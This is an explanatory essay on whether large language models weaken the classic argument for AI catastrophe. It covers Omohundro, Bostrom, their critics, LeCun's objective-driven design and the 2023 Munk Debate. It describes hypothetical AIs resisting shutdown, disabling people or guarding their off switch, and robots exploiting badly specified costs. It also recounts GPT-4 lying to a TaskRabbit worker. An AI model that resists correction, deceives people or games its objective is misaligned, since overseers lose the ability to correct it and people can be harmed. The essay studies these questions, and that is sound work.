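# LeCun, Mitchell, Ng and the argument that language models weaken the case for AI catastrophe

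## The utility-maximizer argument and the objection that no real system fits it, 2008 to 2022

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks. Some prominent machine-learning researchers think LLMs are evidence against the older idea that advanced AI will turn on humanity. They include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute; and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain. Between them, they say that LLMs have no drives or goals of their own, understand the physical world poorly, and look nothing like the machine described in the older arguments.

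That machine is a utility maximizer, a system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility function gives every possible outcome a number for its value to the system, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Theorists developed much of the case for AI catastrophe with such a system in mind, years before ChatGPT, and critics were disputing this picture of AI before LLMs gave them a famous counterexample.

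### The classic argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and presented it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the talk, which he published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it was built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro argued that the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. He argued that it would also copy itself to other machines and take resources, because resources help with almost any goal. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present, without anyone programming them in, "unless explicitly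 counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive". He noted that people file their tax returns because it saves them trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. When LeCun later denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, he is denying that an AI would have such an urge, but the classic argument assumes only that it would have a reason to dominate.

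Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an extremely capable system might have no goal except making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals all give a system reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as survival, resources and better technology. Another is keeping its final goal unchanged, because a system that no longer has the goal of making paperclips will make fewer of them.

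The full argument begins with someone building a system that has a goal and is far more capable than people. The goal differs from what people want, partly because simple goals are easier to build in than human values. Whatever the goal is, the system has reason to resist shutdown and correction, and it succeeds because it is more capable than the people trying to stop it. Bostrom concluded in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating such a machine. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes this line before testing the claim with decision theory.

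An example with invented numbers shows why a utility maximizer might resist being switched off. The operators of a paperclip maximizer decide to shut it down this afternoon. If it accepts, it will finish 1,000 clips first. If it resists, it has a 90% chance of staying on and making 1,000,000 clips, and a 10% chance of failing and making none. Resisting therefore has an expected yield of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 clips, against 1,000 for accepting. Resisting has the higher expected yield whenever its chance of success exceeds 1 in 1,000, so the operators could make resistance much harder without changing the maximizer's choice. That choice depends only on the expected number of clips, and involves no malice, fear of death or concern for what the operators want.

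The result depends on the goal being open-ended. If only the first 1,000 clips counted toward the goal, accepting shutdown would be worth 1,000 for certain and resisting would be worth an expected 900, so the system would let the operators switch it off. Bostrom argued that even a maximizer with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, can keep using resources after it has made them. It can check that there really are 32, and then check again, so long as no other action has higher expected utility.

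The argument also depends on the system running the comparison at all. A machine that merely tends to make clips bends wire when it arrives and fetches another bin when one fills up. In an ordinary week it might make as many clips as the maximizer. But when an operator reaches for the switch, it stops without multiplying 0.9 by a million. Much of the criticism of the classic argument is about whether capable systems will resemble the maximizer or this machine.

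An early version of the criticism targeted the chess robot itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a research project at Utrecht University, objected that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space that its programmers defined. Guarding the power cord is not a move in chess, so no amount of computing power will lead the program to consider it. This seems right about chess programs, but it leaves open what happens when the search space includes the outside world, a rejoinder that appears later in the piece.

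### Why a capable system was supposed to become a maximizer

Omohundro argued that a machine that merely tends to make paper clips would not stay that way. People now call this the coherence argument, and it starts from what goes wrong when preferences are circular.

In an example using Omohundro's cities, a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller has a Chicago ticket and pays a dealer $1 to swap it for a New York ticket. The traveller then pays another $1 to swap New York for Memphis, and another to swap Memphis for Chicago. After three swaps, the traveller has the original ticket and $3 less. In this arrangement, called a money pump, the dealer can repeat the cycle a hundred times and collect $300, while the traveller thinks every swap is a good deal.

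A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s connects money pumps to utility. It puts four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
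- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options does not change which one the agent prefers.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it were choosing the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the ways *s* that the world might be, Cr(*s*) is how likely the agent thinks each one is, and U(*s*, *a*) is how much it values the result of doing *a* in that case. The coherence argument adds that an agent which breaks any of the conditions is open to something like the dealer's trick.

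Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the irrationalities that rivals are currently exploiting. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for all its vulnerabilities in advance and remove them when doing so took few resources, and that the limit of this process is an expected-utility maximizer. If he was right, the initial design hardly matters, because any system that is capable enough would end up as the paperclip machine with a different goal.

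### What the critics found wrong with it

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) showed that being an expected-utility maximizer implies little about how an agent behaves, because any agent perfectly maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do in each possible history of the world and 0 to anything else. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It counts as an expected-utility maximizer and can't be exploited through a series of losing trades, but it isn't trying to take control of anything.

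The same argument applies to the traveller with circular preferences. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may like bananas better at first, carrots a little later and apples after that, in which case its preferences are not circular and the trades are not irrational.

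Saying that a future AI will maximize some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. The paperclip machine is dangerous because its utility function concerns one simple feature of the world, and the theorem does not show that an AI's utility function will be like that. Shah pointed out that Omohundro had assumed goals from the start by defining an AI as a system with goals. Shah did not conclude that AI would be safe. He agreed that nobody would build a twitching superintelligence, and he expected a system with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. A defender of the old argument can reasonably reply that training eliminates twitching systems, because developers keep the systems that get results. But that reply relies on claims about training and what developers want, so the theorem alone is not enough to support the argument.

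Bales went through the rest of the coherence argument premise by premise. Nobody has produced a money pump for continuity, one of the four conditions. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of something terrible, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This behavior is odd, but it does not guarantee a loss. Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denying that the theorems people cite establish what the argument needs.

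Bales's more interesting question is whether a capable system would gain enough from making itself unexploitable to justify the effort. Company boards operate under fierce competition, and many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce exactly the circular preferences that the dealer exploits. (Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, Carol and Alice prefer Z to X.) The boards survive because a cycle does no harm until somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Perfect coherence would give them little protection anyway, since fraud and threats work on coherent agents too. It is also hard to achieve, because calculating expected utilities over a finely described world is computationally intractable, and developers could use the same effort to make a system better at something useful. Bostrom had conceded part of this in 2012, when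 he wrote that agents who do not expect to meet savvy bookmakers lose little by having some incoherent beliefs. Bales still allows for a pressure toward approximate maximizing, mostly in situations that a system meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that the pressure toward goal-directedness is real. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) observed that this pressure has some finite strength, and that nobody can say whether it would produce enough goal-directedness for a disaster without knowing how strong it is and how much a disaster requires.

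Grace calls a machine that pushes toward a goal without maximizing anything a "pseudo-agent". She imagines a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through perhaps a thermostat that also works the windows, to a system that builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Every physical system falls short of the far end because exact maximization is intractable. She can picture a robot made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that tidies a house reliably and has nothing in it that would push it to become more coherent. Even a system that tries to repair its preferences may fail. A system might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas equal to oranges, and prefer oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it then decided to rate oranges and pears equally, its preferences would still be circular.

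Grace also doubts that customers want utility maximizers. They want the work done, and if maximizers are hard to use without damage, customers have a reason to buy something less like a maximizer. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI could make forecasts and run strategy for Walmart without ever generating a plan to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers gave it a pattern of behaviour that doesn't include doing so. Grace offers these points as gaps in the case for catastrophe, and allows that someone may fill them. She also remarks that people are pseudo-agents and finds them close enough to maximizers to be alarming, which is a reason not to take too much comfort from pseudo-agents.

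Other researchers had meanwhile tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. In a simplified version of the best-known result, from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, an agent must pick one of ten states and stay there. One state is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other nine only if it stays on. If ten different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments, so in most of them the best policy avoids shutdown. The full theorem covers agents that keep moving between states, and it compares how many options each choice leaves open.

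David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replied that the count depends on how the states are modelled. He replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the same theorem, most rewards now favour Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to shutdown in the first place. If the agent would go to Dreamland, engineers could easily fix the problem by providing one. Designers also don't choose rewards by shuffling values among outcomes. A decent person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If that person's values were shuffled among the four acts, something other than helping would rank highest in most shuffles, but this is no evidence about what decent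 people do.

Thorstad also objects more broadly that the argument conflates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The example depends on those other values, which the paperclip machine lacks by construction. Someone would therefore have to show that real systems would lack them too, and the theorems do not address this.

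### Competence from imitation

LLMs get their abilities in a way that has little to do with utility maximization. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the actual next token would have got a higher probability, and repeats this until the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including computer programs and legal briefs. Developers next train it on examples of helpful answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from human raters or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. In the first stage, which accounted for most of the training in 2022, the score depends only on text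 that already exists, so the network cannot raise it by changing the world. Omohundro and Bostrom had treated intelligence as skill in choosing means to an end. LLMs had a great deal of skill but no visible goal beyond predicting the next word, and they looked much more like the machine that merely tends to make clips. In 2022, Grace described systems such as GPT as transforming inputs in a known way, without "trying" to bring anything about.

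The break with the old argument is only partial. Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards from what a system comes to optimize internally, if it optimizes anything. A network trained to predict human text need not have predicting text as an aim, and for the same reason its training score cannot show that it has no aims. The reinforcement-learning stage also scores results, which restores some of the selection that the old argument relied on. Grace guessed that the training methods of 2022 produced something closer to her reflex robot, "at least at present", and added that present systems were not the concern.

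The best reply to all these critics does not rely on a utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced his case to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once someone turns you off, you should try to stop them. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is similar and requires only a goal that extends some way into the future. Neither argument requires complete preferences or immunity to money pumps. Bales, who rejects the coherence argument, suggests that what matters may be whether AI systems are goal-directed in some broad sense and which goals they have. He notes that long-term goals that are hard to satisfy could still lead systems to seek survival and resources.

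To plan a five-year expansion of a paperclip factory well, a system has to foresee what could stop the work, such as a power cut or a supplier's bankruptcy, and arrange for the work to continue. A shutdown order in year two could also stop the work, and a competent planner will treat it like the other obstacles unless its design or training marks it as different. Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since a manager with a five-year project has reason to avoid being fired but would not normally kill to keep the job. How far a machine would go depends on what else it values and how far ahead it plans, and in 2022 hardly any language model could carry a plan far enough to test this.

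## LeCun's case: language models lack goals and world models, and their successors can be built safe

LeCun thinks LLMs are too limited to threaten humanity. He also thinks the more capable machines he hopes will replace them can be safe, because engineers will choose their goals. He was already making the argument about engineers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, in a public dispute over a robot that fetches coffee.

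### The coffee robot

In the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among violent social primates, intelligence helped win rank, and rank helped with reproduction. Natural selection also gave animals an instinct to survive. AI systems have no such history, they argued, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They pointed to orangutans, which are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and to female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without clear hierarchies while the males fight over mates. They suggested that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

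In a comment thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a version of the classic argument, which does not rely on the AI having a wish to dominate. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person will switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so the best policy is to press it, however small *p* is.

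LeCun replied that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguard terms. He said designers could add more safeguards if the first ones missed something. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second machine solely to neutralize it. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, saying that such a car would certainly kill people but nobody would be stupid enough to build one.

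A safeguard term fixes the toy problem. If the penalty for disabling a person is 10, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot won't press it whatever *p* is. But the term covers only what its author thought of. Zador remarked that an omnipotent robot would not have to kill anyone because it could put a force field around its off switch. A penalty for disabling people would not prevent this, and Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

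LeCun and Russell disagreed in the same way about Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. To him this showed that people can correct objectives. Russell thought it proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both descriptions of Facebook seem right, but the two men disagree about whether there will always be time to correct the objective. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining existential risk.

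### What LeCun says LLMs are missing

LeCun remarked in the thread that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous AI, they were arguing about the sex of angels. When LLMs became famous, he said they were the wrong design. In a July 2025 conversation, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that LLMs can't understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or plan well enough, and that they "really don't have any objectives". The prompt only weakly specifies what the model should do, because the result depends on how developers trained it. On this view, an LLM in charge of the coffee robot would not be comparing 1 with 1 − *p*.

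LeCun presented a calculation at Harvard, in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), to show why text is not enough. An LLM of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives some 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much as the LLM's training text. The comparison is crude because most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and the architecture LeCun proposes instead of LLMs is meant to discard a lot of it.

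Another complaint is that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it uses as much to answer an easy yes-or-no question as a hard one. This is true of a model that answers immediately, but one that first writes 10,000 tokens of working runs its network 10,000 more times. LeCun thinks real reasoning happens in an abstract mental model and not on paper, "unless you do mathematics, which is a special case, or perhaps coding", an exception that later became important.

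### The error formula

The Harvard slides also contained an argument that LLMs "are doomed" because they write one token after another. If *e* is the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

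The formula's arithmetic is correct, but it relies on two bad assumptions. The first is that every token has the same chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. In a computer program, many tokens are nearly forced, such as a closing bracket, and most of the risk is in a few decisions. The second is that every mistake is permanent. A model that writes "so x = 7" can substitute 7 into the equation, find that it doesn't work, try again and still reach the right answer.

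Checking the model's work makes success much more likely. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and a check catches 99% of the mistakes and makes the model redo those steps. About 1 step in 10,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 0.004%. If a perfect checker can test only the finished answer, a model with LeCun's 0.004% success rate would need about 23,000 independent attempts on average, which would take a lot of computation but is possible.

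By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved major conjectures, with proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. In *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, Imperatrice (2026) reported that a mathematician had used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun's 2024 slides listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for.

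A defender of LeCun could say that reinforcement learning, tools and checkers amount to the major redesign he asked for. This defense has some merit, and in 2025 he predicted that whatever reaches human-level intelligence will no longer be called an LLM. But in the slide, LeCun blamed writing one token after another, which models like Claude still do.

### Which world do LLMs understand?

LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that everywhere else, current AI only replays knowledge that people have already built up (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He explains that predicting the next word works well for tasks made of predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics, but most of the real world is much harder to predict (凤凰网, 2026, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). His explanation doesn't fit very well with the proof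 of a conjecture that no one had proved for over 150 years. A likelier explanation is that computers can check proofs and programs automatically, so training can reward the ones that work.

This exception matters a lot for the argument about catastrophe, because an AI agent acts on computer networks through software and doesn't need to know how to load a dishwasher to copy itself to another server.

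LeCun's broader claim is that LLMs lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially after a given action. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reported him saying in Seoul that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. Experiments on small networks of the same type give mixed evidence. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its choice of moves changed to match. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained another on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers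 forced detours.

There is also a theoretical argument against LeCun. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) cites proofs by Richens and colleagues and by Nayebi that connect sufficiently general goal-directed behavior with having learned a world model, under formal assumptions about the goals and the environment. If those assumptions hold for an agent that can reach many different goals on a computer, it must have learned a lot about how computers respond to its actions. The proofs give no reason to expect that it could also do tasks in a kitchen. After the Riemann proof, as Imperatrice reported, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. He has a point about driving, but "no world model" seems too strong. LLMs appear to have patchy world models that are best in areas with plenty of data and feedback.

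### The machine LeCun wants to build

LeCun's alternative is objective-driven AI, which he laid out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then scores each predicted state *s*:

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

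IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and learning cannot change. It is a weighted sum of terms for conditions such as damage, low battery or a person in pain. TC is the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the system doesn't have to simulate everything to the end. The actor revises its plan until it finds the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action or two, observes the world again and replans. Engineers have used this method, model-predictive control, for decades, though here the system learns its world model and part of its cost.

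In the Harvard lecture, LeCun separated the task objective from guardrails, which are fixed terms that score every predicted state, not only the last. He said in 2025 that a system built this way would be "safe by construction" because it can do nothing except pursue its objective subject to the guardrails.

A kitchen robot might carry a pot of boiling soup to the table while a small child plays on the floor. Its task cost would be the number of seconds the trip takes, and its guardrail cost would be 1,000 times the predicted probability of scalding somebody.

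| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance of scalding | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 10 | 5% | 50 | 60 |
| Go around the counter | 20 | 0.1% | 1 | 21 |
| Wait until the child leaves | 40 | 0% | 0 | 40 |

The robot goes around the counter, as it should. Now suppose its world model was trained on few examples of children darting sideways, and it puts the risk of walking past at 0.2% instead of 5%. The total for that plan is now 10 + 2 = 12, so the robot takes it. The guardrail worked as its designers specified, but it was scoring an inaccurate prediction from the world model.

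A bad specification can do as much damage even when the robot's predictions are perfect. The robot could shut the child in the pantry, which takes 15 seconds and reduces the risk of scalding to zero. The total of 15 beats going around the counter. Replacing the penalty with an absolute limit on the risk of scalding would not rule out the pantry either. The designers would have to add a term about locking people up, and then anticipate other harmful shortcuts.

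Two details of the 2022 design weaken the guarantee. The intrinsic cost terms are fixed, but their weights are set by a module called the configurator, which LeCun calls the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. If the configurator cut the guardrail's weight from 1,000 to 100, walking past the child would have a cost of 15, lower than the cost of about 20 for going around. The design also lets the system turn practiced plans into reflexes, which choose actions without using the world model or the cost, so a guardrail that works only during planning doesn't cover them.

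### Byrnes's objection and the jet engine

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's suggestions for a robot include pain, hunger and curiosity. A robot that minimizes hunger and expects people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger would not be enough, because the system may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell would give it the same reasons to seek control.

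LeCun also suggested terms for empathy, such as a low cost when people nearby are joyful. Byrnes guessed that people might rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, a network would learn to imitate the ratings, and engineers would freeze that network into the cost module. A robot could then score very well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin while they thanked it. It might also find strange video textures that the frozen network wrongly rates well. The critic has a similar weakness, since it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything it has seen. These errors matter more because the planner searches for the lowest estimate. If the critic scores a million plans and badly underestimates the cost of ten, those ten are likely to rank near the top.

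Byrnes accepts that a solution is possible in principle, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his post, proposed changes to the architecture that might deal with the problems. Byrnes thinks researchers should answer the question before going ahead with the research program, and he objects that LeCun treated it as one detail among many.

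In the 2025 conversation, LeCun said that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. He expects engineers to refine them over decades, as they did jet engines, until an AI is about as likely to do something dangerous as the next airliner is to blow up. He also expects to start with machines at the level of a rat or a cat, which would leave time to learn. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, pointed out that aviation is one of the most regulated industries. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass tests before anyone can sell it, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small.

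Gradual progress is the best part of this answer, since a clumsy robot that finds loopholes would teach its designers a lot without doing much harm. But airliners became safe partly through accidents, and LeCun had noted in the 2019 thread that early jetliners lost wings. Investigators could study a crash while the rest of the world went on as before. People dispute whether that would be true if a superintelligent machine escaped control. Such a machine could also search for weaknesses that its designers forgot to test, which a wing can't do.

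The design is closer to the paperclip maximizer than any LLM is. It has an explicit objective, a model of the consequences and a search for the best plan, and minimizing expected cost is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, with utility defined as negative cost. Critics of the classic argument doubted that capable systems would take this form, but LeCun proposes to build one deliberately. His 2019 point that the robot's motivation ends once it has delivered the coffee doesn't apply to this design, because the 2022 agent's ultimate goal is to minimize its intrinsic cost "over the long run". However, engineers would be able to read the agent's hard-wired objectives, which they can't do with an LLM. That is an advantage if the objectives are right and the networks that predict and score the future are accurate.

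### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build such systems. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's investment in the idea at $1.03 billion, and reported that preprints from LeCun's circle supported his approach and also showed that current models are brittle. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

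The clearest demonstration so far is V-JEPA 2, a world model developed at Meta during LeCun's time there, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen in a video instead of every pixel. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video of robots. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to plan how to pick up objects and put them down, without any training data from those robots or any reward for the task. This is good evidence that a machine can plan with a world model it has learned mostly by watching. Testing LeCun's claim about safety would require a guardrail, a task the robot could finish faster by getting around the guardrail, and a planner capable of finding a way to do so.

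## Mitchell and Ng in 2023: the Munk Debate and the demand for a concrete path to extinction

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

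Andrew Ng answered the following week in his newsletter, The Batch. In *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did see risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power. The fears of extinction reminded him of old panics about elevators and recorded sound. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, so he promised to talk to people who might be able to explain the danger and to report back.

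Ng had been more dismissive in 2015, when he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's 2015 objection was about timing, but by 2023 he was asking for a plausible sequence of events that ends in extinction. Melanie Mitchell made a similar demand later in June at the Munk Debate in Toronto.

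### The debate in Toronto

The resolution debated on June 22 was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed all four shortly before the debate.

Tegmark described three ways that AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people drove species extinct as a by-product of cutting down rainforest for money. Somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible might tell an obedient superintelligence to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control or needed.

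Bengio said that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wasn't dangerous by itself. It lacked some ingredients of deliberate reasoning, which researchers might find in a few years or a few decades. He thought that once AI smarter than people was easy to get, someone would almost certainly give it catastrophic instructions, through malice or misunderstanding. He also repeated the classic argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself.

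LeCun made his jet-engine comparison and said he had a design in mind. He argued that superintelligence would not simply emerge one day, because engineers would have to build it in stages, and that they wouldn't build it if they couldn't make it safe. Bad people might use AI, he said, but good people are more numerous and better funded, so they would have better AI.

He also told The Hub that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would still be unsafe if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried, because he didn't believe scaling would do that, and he bet that LLMs would disappear within five years. His reassurance therefore depended on LLMs staying limited or disappearing. The bet has about a year and a half left, and the leading systems are still LLMs.

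### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell was the most skeptical of the four. LeCun expected superhuman AI and thought engineers could control it, while Mitchell saw no sign that it would arrive in the foreseeable future.

Mitchell began by defining "existential" as something that would essentially kill off all of humanity, and argued that anyone who uses the word needs evidence for a claim that extreme. She accepted that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but said these harms fall far short of that definition. The moderator's definition was broader and included a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so Tegmark's third scenario would count even if nobody died at first. Mitchell replied to that scenario that she saw no evidence AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life.

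Mitchell wouldn't guess what AI will be like in 500 years, but she was sure that the systems of 2023 had no desires or agency of their own. She argued that people project goals onto anything that talks fluently. Her example was a popular story in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and lied about having poor eyesight. Mitchell looked into the story and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web. A human tester suggested TaskRabbit and did all the typing. This corrects the story about who took the initiative, but it does less to explain away the lie, since in OpenAI's own account GPT-4 came up with the excuse after reasoning that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot.

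Mitchell then attacked the idea of a machine that destroys humanity by misreading a request. Suppose someone asks a superintelligence to fix climate change, and it gets rid of the people who cause the emissions. It would have to be clever enough to defeat every government on Earth, yet unable to work out that the person wanted humanity to survive. According to Video Highlight's video summary, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She thinks intelligence includes understanding a request and the reasons for it.

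She had been making this argument for years. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, blamed such fears on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a 2021 podcast debate with Russell in which she said that a machine that couldn't tell what we mean by incomplete instructions would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. She may be right about the word "intelligent", but a system better than people at hacking and persuasion would be dangerous whatever we called it.

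The more important reply is that a machine could understand perfectly what we want and still not act on it. A call-center worker paid by the number of calls knows that the company wants its customers helped, but may still hang up on the difficult ones. Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's design, wrote after the debate that "common sense" covers two different things, knowing that mice are smaller than elephants and knowing that it's bad to murder your friend and take his stuff. An intelligent sociopath knows both facts but doesn't care about the second. Byrnes expects AI to turn out the same way unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and find new technical ideas.

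This reply defeats the claim that intelligence alone would keep us safe, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce a sociopath. On that question, LLMs help Mitchell's case. In the older scenarios, a programmer had to write down the machine's goal before the machine understood anything, so any mistake in the wording stayed in the goal. An LLM learns a lot about what people mean by their requests before developers train it to follow them, and the later training can build on that. According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, Mitchell also expects people to socialize AI in effect, because they build it to be useful to them, and expects ethics to come along with common sense. She accepts that a system might find dangerously creative ways to reach a goal, but researchers have to measure how often that happens.

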